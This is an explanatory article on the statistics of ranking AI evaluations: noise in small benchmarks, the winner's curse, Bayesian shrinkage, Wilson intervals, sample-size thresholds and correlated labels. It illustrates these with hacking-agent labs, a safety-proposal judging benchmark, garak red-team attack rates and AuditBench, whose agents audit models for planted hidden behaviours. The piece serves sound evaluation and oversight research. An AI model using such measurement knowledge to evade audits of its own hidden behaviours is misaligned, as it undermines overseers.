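BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks AI models as hacking agents. Each model attacks 100 labs (practice websites and web services with security flaws) without source code or hints. A lab counts as solved only if the agent proves four successive stages of the attack. The work resembles red-teaming, though the agents look for flaws in ordinary software rather than in AI models. Automatic checks confirm each success, so wrong labels should be rare.

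On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first with 22 labs. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 21 each, Grok 4.7 had 18, and the next model had 12.

The one-lab lead is too small to mean much, however much the agents' solved labs overlap. Labs where two agents get the same result don't help to separate them. If the agents are equally good and their results differ on d labs, each of those labs is a coin toss, and the gap between their totals has a standard error of √d labs. Since d is at least 1, a one-lab lead is at most one standard error. By the same reasoning, the leader's four-lab lead over Grok 4.7 is at most two standard errors. Its ten-lab lead over fifth place is between 1.7 and 3.2 standard errors, depending on how much the two agents' solved labs overlap, so that lead is more likely to be real.

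The reliability formula gives a rough estimate of the excess in the top score. The 20 ranked models solved 10.3 labs on average, and their scores have a variance of 36. If luck affects each model independently, noise accounts for about 9 of that, which makes the reliability 0.75. The leader's expected true rate is then 10.3 + 0.75 × 11.7, or about 19%, so its score of 22% is about 3 points too high. The excess is smaller if the models tend to succeed and fail on the same labs.

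The order at the top also depends on the scoring rules. BB Arena gives agents a second try at labs they fail, and the published totals include those retries. DeepSeek has the best result on first attempts, with 17 labs solved. The ranking leaves out 11 of the 31 tested configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) because safety refusals stopped them in more than 10 labs.

When scores can't separate the leaders, price may be a better way to choose among them. The full set of labs cost $923 to run with Claude Opus 5 and $33 with DeepSeek.

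### Nineteen judges and 92 pairs

AI judges are also hard to rank when human experts supply the labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge safety research proposals by asking them to pick which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. Ten researchers provided the judgments and discussed their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark kept only cases where a researcher was strongly confident and rated the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of them.

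Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points, so Fable 5 is about two standard errors above chance. That would be modest evidence of skill if the model had been chosen in advance, but Baig and colleagues compared 19 models, and Fable 5 scored highest. If all 19 had made choices unrelated to the researchers' preferences and to each other's, the best would have scored just under 60% on average, so luck alone would produce a top score about as high as Fable 5's.

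That calculation is approximate. Language models often make similar choices, so there may have been fewer than 19 independent chances to get lucky. But the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so each score is noisier than it would be with 92 independent labels.

Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 has real skill. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum. It rose by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when the model had to score one proposal at a time, and no other model improved with effort in both formats. But the 60% put Fable 5 on top, so it probably includes good luck, and comparing it with the model's other scores will tend to show a rise even if the model didn't improve. The second format uses the same pairs, so it doesn't rule out luck.

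Fable 5 also did better when the two proposals answered different research questions. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of those 74 pairs, which is more than three standard errors above chance and the most promising result in the study. Its overall agreement was only 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question, which the researchers had instructions not to do. This may explain the difference, but 18 pairs is a very small sample.

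The gap between Fable 5 and human experts is better established. Baig and colleagues estimate, based on 85 of the pairs, that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 scores 17 points lower, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors if the errors in the two figures are independent. Correcting for the winner's curse would lower Fable 5's score but not the human estimate, so the gap would widen. The ranking of the models has much less support. Baig and colleagues give each model a margin of roughly 10 points either way, which they say makes the models difficult to compare.

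Finding out whether Fable 5's score would fall on a retest would require a new set of labelled pairs, because rerunning it on the old ones would preserve any luck in which pairs the benchmark included. Testing newer models on the old pairs wouldn't answer the question either, because a near-chance score from a different model wouldn't show that Fable 5 had been lucky.

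## How does Bayesian shrinkage correct a score, and when does it change the order?

Xu and colleagues' correction needs every entry's result on every task, but records for safety tools are often patchier. One tool may have four labels and another a hundred, all from different cases. Bayesian shrinkage needs only the number of labels and successes for each tool. It starts with a prior, the distribution of true success rates assumed before seeing a tool's own labels, and moves each score towards the prior's average. Scores with fewer labels move further, so their order can change.

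### Ten imaginary labels

A Beta(a, b) prior gives each possible true rate p a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). If a tool succeeds on s of n independent cases, the probability of that record is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s). By Bayes' theorem, the updated weight is proportional to the product:

p^(a+s−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−s−1)

This has the same form as the prior. So the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The average of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of the two, which gives

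estimated true rate = (a + s)/(a + b + n)

A Beta(a, b) prior therefore acts like a + b imaginary labels, of which a are successes. In the invented population of tools, true rates follow Beta(6, 4), so each tool starts with ten imaginary labels, six of them successes. Its n real labels get a weight of n/(n + 10), which is the reliability.

| Record | Observed score | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
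|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 10/14 | 71% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 15/20 | 75% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 22/30 | 73% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 86/110 | 78% |

The tool with the perfect record falls from first to last. Its four successes raise its estimate from 60% to 71%, but more than one in six tools from this population would get their first four cases right, so the record isn't very impressive. The last two tools have the same observed score, but the estimate for the one with more labels stays closer to that score.

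The new order is still uncertain, because the tool with 80 successes has only a 60% chance of being truly better than the one with 9 out of 10. The posterior also gives a 95% chance that the true rate is between 46% and 91% for the tool with four labels, and between 70% and 85% for the tool with a hundred.

### When the order stays the same

If all the tools have the same prior and the same number of labels, a tool with more successes always gets a higher estimate, so shrinkage doesn't change the order. With 20 labels each, the gaps between the invented tools shrink by a third, but the same tool ranks first.

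*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for language models that answer the same questions the same number of times. With a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, the Bayesian ranking is the same as the ranking by average score. AuditBench's configurations all had the same number of runs, so shrinking their scores towards a single average would not change their order either.

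Shrinkage always makes the top score more realistic, but it can put a different tool first only if the tools have different amounts of evidence or different priors.

### Estimating the prior from the scores

Nobody knows the true distribution of real tools' success rates, so empirical Bayes has to estimate it from their scores. Suppose each tool has n labels, and the scores have an average of m and a variance of V. If the tools were equally good, noise alone would produce a variance of about m(1 − m)/n. Any variance beyond that is evidence of true differences:

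variance of true rates = (V − m(1 − m)/n)/(1 − 1/n)

The divisor is a small adjustment, needed because tools that differ have slightly less noise on average than equal tools with the same mean. For a Beta prior, the number of imaginary labels is then

a + b = m(1 − m)/(variance of true rates) − 1

Suppose a large group of tools has 20 labels each, and their scores have an average of 60% and a variance of 0.0327. Noise would account for 0.24/20, or 0.012, of that variance. Subtracting it and dividing by 0.95 gives an estimated variance of 0.0218 for the tools' true scores, so a + b is 0.24/0.0218 − 1, or 10. Since the average is 60%, the prior is Beta(6,4).

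Estimating the prior from the scores works badly with only a few tools, because the variance of five scores is a noisy estimate. If five tools are drawn from this population and given 20 labels each, roughly one time in six their scores will differ by less than noise alone would predict. The estimated variance of true rates will then be zero, and every tool will get the same estimate. About one time in ten, the variance of the scores will be nearly twice as large as it should be, and the prior will count for only three or four labels. With 20 tools, the chance of wrongly finding no differences falls below 1%.

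A fuller Bayesian analysis averages over many plausible priors instead of picking one. The prior can also draw on outside evidence. Hariri and colleagues suggest using an older version's results as the prior for a new version, which would suit safety tools that are updated often.

### James, Stein and 18 baseball players

Shrinkage can be justified without believing in any prior. Suppose there are at least three unknown quantities to estimate, each from one measurement with the same amount of bell-shaped noise. In 1961, James and Stein showed that pulling all the measurements towards a chosen value gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are.

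Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain the rule as a form of empirical Bayes. Their version pulls k measurements towards their own average and needs at least four of them:

estimate = average + (1 − (k − 3)σ²/S) × (measurement − average)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the sum of the squared distances from the average. If the measurements differ by little more than noise, S is small and they move most of the way to the average, but if they differ greatly, they hardly move.

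The benefit is small when there are few quantities. If the prior is bell-shaped and its average is known, the original rule achieves on average (k − 2)/k of the improvement that someone who knew the whole prior could get, where k is the number of quantities. That is a third for three quantities, 60% for five and 90% for 20.

Efron and Morris tested shrinkage on 18 major league baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. After they rescaled the averages so that the noise had a variance of about 1, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56. Shrinkage cut this to 5.01 and gave closer estimates for 15 of the 18 players.

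The method moved each player's rescaled average 79% of the way to the group average, because most of the differences between players after 45 attempts were luck. In the invented population of tools, a score based on 45 labels would move only 18% of the way, because the tools differ from one another much more than the players did.

James and Stein's guarantee applies only to the total error, so shrinkage can make an individual estimate worse. Roberto Clemente had the highest early batting average, .400, which shrinkage reduced to .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was slightly worse than the raw one. Efron and Morris already knew from other seasons that he was exceptional. They tried limiting how far any estimate could move. A loose limit gave Clemente .334 and reduced the total error further, while a tighter one gave him .351 but increased the total error.

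Shrinkage didn't change the order of the 18 players because they all had 45 attempts. It did reorder the cities in Efron and Morris's other example, which covered the rates of a parasitic infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the rate expected for its residents' ages, but with a standard error of 30 points. Shrinkage reduced the 29% to 3.5%, and the city fell to 12th. The city that moved into first place had been 21% above its expected rate with a standard error of 4 points, so shrinkage barely lowered its score.

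### Why the winner needs no extra correction

If the prior is right, the top tool's score needs no second correction after shrinkage, even though people chose the tool for its high score. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes Dawid's explanation from 1994 that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so choosing a tool based on those data adds no new information.

In the invented population, the tools that got 18 of their 20 cases right have an average true rate of 24/30, or 80%. Whether one of these tools came first in its ranking depended on how its rivals scored. When the prior is known, rivals' scores are no evidence about a tool's own true rate, so the 18-of-20 tools that came first also average 80%.

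*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes an example by Senn that compares drug compounds. The noise has four times the variance of the true effects, so the best estimate of any compound's effect is one fifth of its measured effect, whether or not it ranked first. If the compounds come from a class whose average effect is unknown, the other compounds' results also affect the estimate because they help estimate that average, but ranking first still makes no difference in itself.

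A wrong prior removes this protection. With 20 equal tools and 20 labels each, the top score averages just under 80%. Someone who uses a Beta(6,4) prior assumes the tools really differ and shrinks that score only to 73%, which is still 13 points too high. As with raw scores, the error grows with the number of tools. With 1,000 equal tools, the top score averages 92% and shrinks only to 81%, which is 21 points too high.

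A uniform prior is worth only two imaginary labels, so it can shrink a score too little, even though it can look like a neutral choice. In the mixed population, it would give a tool that scored 18 of 20 an estimate of 86%, but such tools average 80%.

Selective reporting is a separate problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies experiments at Meta that test product changes. If each experiment tests a different change, a correct posterior needs no adjustment for the company's choice of which to launch, but it does need adjustment if the company tests one change many times and counts only the successful tests.

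The same applies to a tool maker who runs a tool on ten sets of 20 cases and publishes the best result. If the tool's true rate is 60%, the best score will average about 76%, and the Beta(6,4) prior will reduce it only to 71%. The calculation should include all 200 labels, which would bring the estimate very close to 60%.

### Three ways to order the same tools

The estimated true rate is the average of the posterior, but a ranking can also use other features of it. One is a tool's expected rank, which is its average position across all the true rates the tools could plausibly have. Others are the chance that the tool is the best in the group and the chance that its true rate exceeds some high bar. The table shows these measures for the four tools, with a bar of 85%.

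| Record | Estimated true rate | Expected rank | Chance of being the best of the four | Chance of a true rate above 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 71% | 2.8 | 22% | 12% |
| 9 of 10 | 75% | 2.4 | 29% | 14% |
| 16 of 20 | 73% | 2.7 | 17% | 6% |
| 80 of 100 | 78% | 2.0 | 33% | 3% |

Ranking by expected rank gives the same order here as ranking by estimated rate. Ranking by the chance of being best moves the tool with four labels above the one with 16 of 20, because so little is known about it that it could still be excellent. Ranking by the chance of exceeding 85% moves the tool with 80 of 100 from first to last, because its hundred labels show that it is good but make a rate above 85% unlikely.

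Someone who needs one tool for the next case should use the estimated rate, because that is the probability that the tool will get the case right. The chance of being best is more useful to someone who wants an outstanding tool and can test several candidates further. Expected rank is harder to justify for choosing a tool, because it ignores the size of the gaps between tools. Scoring a tenth of a point below another tool worsens a tool's rank as much as scoring 30 points below it.

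*Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) proves that ranking by the posterior average and ranking by the chance of exceeding a high bar give the same order when all measurements are equally precise. When precision varies, the posterior average tends to favour entries with precise measurements. Ranking by the chance of exceeding the bar is best for finding the top few, but its advantage can be modest. In a simulation based on Los Angeles teachers that allowed at most 5% of the picks to be wrong, it found 55% of the entries in the extreme 5%, compared with 52% for the posterior average.

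Choosing the wrong bar can do more damage. In another simulated population, 5% of the entries were far better than the rest. Ranking entries by their chance of belonging to that 5% found 69% of them, while ranking by their chance of being above zero found 39%. With the lower bar, entries that were almost certainly decent but not outstanding ranked higher.

No method can make up for very noisy data. Gu and Koenker simulated a population in which noise and true differences had equal variance, as they do for the invented tools with ten labels each. Even when the prior was known exactly, 53% of the entries picked as the top tenth didn't belong there. When the true differences had five times the variance of the noise, as they would with about 50 labels per tool, the figure was still 30%.

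They found the same difficulty in records from 3,230 US kidney dialysis centres, which they ranked by death rates relative to those expected for their patients. About 43% of the centres picked as the best 22% probably didn't belong in that group, whether they were picked by raw scores or James–Stein estimates. Shrinkage can therefore make the scores much more accurate while barely improving the choice of winners. Limiting the expected share of wrong picks to 20% reduced the list from 711 centres to 230.

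### Models with several levels

The beta-binomial rule treats all of a tool's labels as independent and all the tools as one group. Real tests have more structure, such as AuditBench's repeated runs on related target models. A hierarchical model can represent this with a term for each level:

log-odds of success = overall average + tool + type of case + tool's particular strength on that type

The log-odds of a success rate p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The model shrinks the last three terms towards zero, which statisticians call partial pooling. The amount of shrinkage depends on how much tools and cases appear to differ. If a tool has only three labels on a certain type of case, its estimate for that type also depends on its results on other types and on how well other tools did on that type.

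*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for building such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper recommends it especially for tests with fewer than 20 results each, which are common when a single agent run is expensive. Its first worked example, which has plenty of data, shows that the model can also keep the subject with more questions from dominating the overall score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers would give 78%, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two subjects, with wide uncertainty.

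Whether midway is right depends on the mix of cases the tool will face in use. Its overall score should reflect that mix, which may not match the sizes of the test sets or an equal weighting.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude too readily that two models perform equivalently. Their rule requires only that one model's range of plausible scores lie entirely inside the other's. The range for the tool with 4 of 4, from 46% to 91%, contains the whole range for the tool with 80 of 100 because so little is known about the first tool. This is no evidence that the two tools are equally good.

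*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with other methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of results. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. NIST, the US standards institute, found that a similar family of models gave about the same average scores as simpler calculations. The models required more assumptions, some of which can be checked, but they estimated uncertainty more efficiently when those assumptions fitted the data.

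Sometimes nobody has recorded which labels belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups test prompts automatically by similarity of meaning. Its model assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate and gives each group equal weight in the average. It then averages the results over different possible numbers of groups.

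One test used four sets of attacks from garak, the open-source red-team tool, against two small language models. Accounting for how the prompts were grouped reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%, compared with methods that ignored the grouping. Treating the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

On one set of attacks, 31% succeeded against one model and 21% against the other. After grouping, the rates were 26% and 24%, so most of the apparent difference in safety had come from many similar prompts. The reported uncertainty ranges were often very narrow, but they only describe performance on the groups in the test, so new kinds of attack could give quite different results.

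Grouping also affects how much a score should shrink. If a tool gets 16 of 20 cases right but the 20 labels carry as much information as five independent ones, its record should count as 4 of 5. With a Beta(6,4) prior, this lowers the tool's estimate from 73% to 67%.

### Which tools belong together?

Shrinking one tool's score assumes that the other tools' scores are relevant to it. That is reasonable for 20 similar red-team tools, but less so for a mixture of attack generators, auditing agents and judges. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) treats relevance as a general problem for empirical Bayes.

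The choice of group can decide which tool ranks higher even when both have the same number of labels. Suppose one tool gets 16 of 20 right and belongs to a group that averages 60%, while another gets 15 of 20 right and belongs to a group that averages 75%. If each prior counts as ten labels, their estimates are 73% and 75%, so the second tool ranks higher despite its lower score. The two makers would disagree about whether this is fair, because the first tool ranks lower only because of its group's average.

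A hierarchical model can make the choice matter less by shrinking each tool towards its own group's average and each group towards the overall average. If the groups are similar, the model pools them almost completely. But it can't estimate the differences between groups well if there are only two or three. The maintainers of a ranking still have to define the groups, and they should do that before seeing the scores and check whether other sensible groupings would change the winner.

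The prior's shape also matters, because a bell-shaped prior fits poorly when a few entries are far better than the rest. In Gu and Koenker's simulations, methods that assumed a bell-shaped prior found noticeably fewer of the outstanding entries, while methods that estimated the prior's shape from the data did almost as well as methods given the true distribution. But estimating the shape takes many entries. Gu and Koenker used 10,000 at a time in their Los Angeles simulation, far more than any ranking of safety tools has.

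Critics of Bayesian methods object that these choices are subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the assumptions are at least stated openly, so others can criticise them, and that data can easily overturn mild priors. They also recommend checking what results a prior would predict before using it. Ranking by raw scores is also a choice, because it gives no weight to past experience with similar tools.

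*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chooses a non-Bayesian approach to small AI tests, though it concedes that one of its own recommendations for calculating intervals counts in favour of Bayesian ones. It considers the choice less important than the common failure to report any uncertainty.

### Does shrinkage hold back excellent newcomers?

Shrinkage underrates a good new tool at first. Under a Beta(6,4) prior, a new tool with a true success rate of 95% starts with an estimate of 60%, the same as any other newcomer. Nine successes in a row would raise its estimate to 79%, ahead of the tool with 80 successes out of 100. The delay is short if the newcomer gets labels quickly, but it can last indefinitely if only highly ranked tools get used.

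Mudd and colleagues try to protect outstanding results by shrinking extreme scores less. Suppose the noise and the true differences have equal variance. Ordinary shrinkage then removes half of a score's distance from the average, however large that distance is. Their method removes 0.9 standard errors from a score 3 standard errors above average, and only 0.4 from one 10 above. They report that it outperformed existing methods in simulations and on Meta's own experiments.

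This protection makes estimates less accurate when the ordinary prior is right. Mudd and colleagues' formula gives about 77% to two of the four invented tools, the one with 4 of 4 and the one with 80 of 100. Tools with 4 of 4 average 71% in this population, so the formula overestimates them by about 6 points. It makes more sense where exceptional tools are more common than a Beta(6,4) prior implies.

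Starting every newcomer at the average also lets the maker of a below-average tool raise its score by re-registering it under a new name. A tool with 8 successes in 20, for example, has an estimate of 47% and could gain 13 points this way.

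## How many labels should a tool have before it is ranked?

Shrinkage gives every tool an estimate, even a tool with no labels. A simpler remedy is a minimum-sample threshold, which keeps a tool out of the ranking until it has a set number of labels. The right number depends on the ranking's purpose and on whether the labels are independent.

### Small samples at both ends

In the late 1990s, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began supporting small schools across the United States. One argument for them was that small schools were unusually common among those with the best results. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes how Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this with fifth-grade scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as chance would give, but so were nine of the 50 worst. A school's size made almost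 no difference to its fifth-grade scores, and in eleventh grade the larger schools did better.

Small schools crowd both ends of the list because their averages are noisier. The equation in Wainer's title, which Abraham de Moivre published in 1730, gives the standard error of an average as

σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of single results and n is their number. For a tool that is either right or wrong on each case, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so this is the same formula as for the standard error of a tool's score.

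Wainer found the same pattern in kidney cancer. The US counties with the lowest death rates are mostly rural, and so are the counties with the highest. A county of 100 people has one of the lowest rates if nobody dies of the disease, and one of the highest if one person does.

In the invented population of tools, where true success rates average 60%, about one in eight tools with five labels would score 100%, and slightly more would score 20% or less. Among tools with 100 labels, almost none would score 100%, and fewer than one in 100 would score 20% or less. If both groups are ranked together by raw score, the tools with five labels will fill the top and the bottom.

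### Enough labels for a reliable ranking

One way to set a threshold is to choose a reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences. If a tool's prior is worth k imaginary labels, its reliability with n real labels is n/(n + k). Solving for n gives

n = k × r/(1 − r)

In the invented population, k is 10, so a reliability of 80% requires 40 labels per tool. More similar tools need many more labels. If their true rates still average 60% but have a standard deviation of only 5 points, k is 0.24/0.0025 − 1, or 95, and the same reliability requires 380 labels per tool.

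| Standard deviation of true rates | Labels for 70% reliability | For 80% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 24 | 40 | 90 |
| 10 points | 54 | 92 | 207 |
| 5 points | 222 | 380 | 855 |

Health researchers use this method to decide how many patients a doctor or hospital needs before they publish the results. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* counts a reliability above 0.7 as high and 0.4 to 0.7 as acceptable. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* studied pneumonia treatment at US veterans' hospitals and found that reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 19 cases per hospital system for one measure and 56 for another.

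The requirement can also become impractical. *The discriminative power of patient experience surveys* found that most measures needed between 70 and 331 patients per provider to reach a reliability of 0.8, but measures on which the providers barely differed needed between 975 and 4,313. When tools differ this little, saying that they are about equally good may be more useful than collecting more labels.

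This threshold is hard to calculate in advance because k has to be estimated from the scores. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* found that different methods could give substantially different reliabilities for the same data, especially when providers had a median of only 20 to 40 patients. The paper does not suggest a general minimum.

A reliability of 80% also leaves doubt about individual tools. With 40 labels each, the true rates of tools with the same score still have a standard deviation of about 6 or 7 points. The scores separate good tools from bad ones fairly well, but they can't determine the order of the best few.

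### Enough labels to compare two tools

If the purpose is to show that one tool is better than another, the threshold should depend on the smallest gap worth detecting. Suppose the true rates are 60% and 70%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of announcing a difference between equal tools and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, which is called 80% power. The number of independent labels per tool is then about

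n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)/0.1²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required power. The result is 353, or 356 with a common refinement that pools the two rates when calculating the false-alarm limit. Detecting a 5-point gap, between 60% and 65%, takes about four times as many labels.

Tools need fewer labels when they are tested on the same cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one tool's result from the other's on each case and then averaging the differences. If a case is hard for both tools, its difficulty cancels out. When the two tools' results have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed falls from about 353 labels per tool to 177 shared cases.

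These numbers apply to two tools chosen before anyone saw any scores. Twenty tools make 190 pairs, and splitting the 5% false-alarm allowance equally among the pairs raises the requirement from 353 to about 900 independent labels per tool. Repeatedly checking the results as labels arrive also increases false alarms.

Choosing between two tools takes far fewer labels than the 356 needed to claim publicly that one beats the other. If the true rates are 60% and 70% and each tool has 100 independent labels, the worse tool will score higher only about 6% of the time. If the tools cost the same and nobody has to switch, it is sensible to choose the higher scorer even when the gap is not statistically significant.

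### Enough labels for a useful error bar

A threshold can also limit the width of each tool's error bar. Under the normal approximation, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a tool that scores 60%, narrowing the interval to 10 points either side takes 92 labels, and narrowing it to 5 points takes 369.

The normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT) is poor when there are few labels. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also did badly.

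The approximation fails because it uses the observed score to estimate the noise, so a perfect record gets no error bar. A Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true rate p that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For example, a tool with a true rate of 60% would get four successes out of four about 13% of the time, so 60% stays in the interval.

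| Record | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 100% to 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 72% to 88% | 71% to 87% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior; the two performed about equally well. For the record of 4 out of 4, the Bayesian interval runs from 48% to 99%.

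Both methods suit a tool considered on its own. They don't use the other tools' scores, so they can overestimate a tool picked from the top of a ranking. With a Beta(6,4) prior, the interval for 9 of 10 is 54% to 91%, noticeably lower than Wilson's.

### When 896 runs are worth 45 labels

All of these thresholds count independent labels. Real labels often come in groups, such as repeated runs on one model or many versions of one prompt, and a tool that succeeds on one member of a group will probably succeed on the others. If the groups have m labels each, and two labels from the same group have a correlation of c, grouping multiplies the variance of the score by

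1 + (m − 1)c

Statisticians call this the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size.

Correcting for related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled one model's standard error, so the test provided about as much information as 1,000 independent questions.

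*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the correlation between problems from the same source varies across benchmarks. In a set of school maths problems, those built from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from just 10 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 when each problem came from a different template. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only as precise as about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

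AuditBench has 896 runs per tool but only 14 planted behaviours, so each behaviour accounts for 64 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report the correlation between runs on the same behaviour. If it were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect would be 1 + 63 × 0.3, or 19.9, and the 896 runs would be equivalent to about 45 independent labels. The standard error of the top tool's 58% would then rise from 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

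Using Qiu's two correlations instead would give a standard error of 3 or 11 points. The published counts suggest that the correlation is not close to zero. The default agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on one behaviour and 17 of 64 on another, compared with 35.5% of runs overall. This spread implies a correlation of at least about 0.1 for that agent, whatever its results on the other 12 behaviours.

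More runs on the same behaviours would barely help. If the correlation is 0.3, doubling the runs to 1,792 would raise the effective sample size from 45 to 46, and no number of runs could raise it above 47. Doubling the number of behaviours instead would raise it to 90. One run on each of the 56 models, a sixteenth of the current total, would be worth about 29 independent labels. So a fixed budget is usually better spent on more behaviours and fewer runs of each, although building the extra test models is expensive too.

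The larger error applies only to claims about new behaviours. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). If someone only wants to know how well a tool finds these 14 behaviours in these 56 models, the differences between behaviours add no uncertainty. But people choosing an auditing tool want it to find flaws that nobody has planted, so generalized accuracy matters more to them.

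Comparisons between tools can be more precise than the scores themselves, because all the tools were scored on the same behaviours. Scaffolded text completion beat the default agent by 22.5 points. With a standard error of just over 7 points on each score, that lead is 2.2 times its standard error if the errors in the two scores are independent, and 3.1 times if their correlation is 0.5. So text completion probably helps on similar new behaviours, at least when the mix of training methods is the same.

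Its 4.8-point lead over the second-placed tool is much weaker evidence. That lead would reach two standard errors only if the two tools' errors were correlated at about 0.95. Pairing also helps less when two tools are good at different things, as with Petri's results and ordinary chat.

The correlation is hard to estimate from a test with few groups. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole groups. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% with two software projects. With one project they never contained it, because differences between projects can't be measured from a single project. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the usual correction for grouped questions gave unreliable intervals on small tests, while a Bayesian model of the groups worked well.

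Qiu solves this by estimating the correlation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, three earlier entries were enough to predict how much the concentration on two projects would increase a typical new entry's error. The maintainers of a tool ranking could do the same with tools they have already tested. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for calculating grouped errors and sample sizes.

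Labels also share a source when one AI judge produces all of them. If that judge is too lenient, the error affects every label, so adding more cases doesn't reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 44% of the variance in the overall score of a safety test with three AI judges to differences between the judges' averages. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by about half but cost nine times as much.

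### Cut-offs, shrinkage and cautious scores

A fixed minimum number of labels is easy to explain and needs no prior. Arena, which ranks AI models by people's votes, requires at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before a model appears on its leaderboard, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If the votes date from before the model's public release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

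A minimum number of labels can exclude a good tool that falls just short of it. If the minimum is 40, a tool that gets 39 out of 39 right is left off the list, while one that gets 20 out of 40 right is included. The ranking discards the first tool's labels, although they are strong evidence that it is better. A minimum can exclude a large share of candidates when data are scarce. *Stability of hospital quality indicators over time* left out German hospitals that treated too few patients in a year to expect even one case of the outcome it was measuring. This excluded between about 11% and 40% of hospitals, depending on the condition. Rare harms would create the same problem for safety tools.

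A cut-off also does not correct the scores of the tools that pass it. In the invented population, tools that get 36 out of 40 right score 90%, but their true rate averages 84%.

Shrinkage corrects those scores and uses every label, without a sharp cutoff on the number of labels, but the prior may be wrong. It can also confuse readers, who may see a tool with a perfect record ranked below one that has made 20 mistakes.

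A third method ranks tools by the lower end of the Wilson interval. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, proposed this for websites where users rate things, and reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg took it up. For a tool with observed score s and n labels, the lower bound is

(s + z²/(2n) − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²)))/(1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives 51% for 4 of 4, 60% for 9 of 10, 58% for 16 of 20 and 71% for 80 of 100. This is the same order that shrinkage produced for those four tools, and it didn't require a prior.

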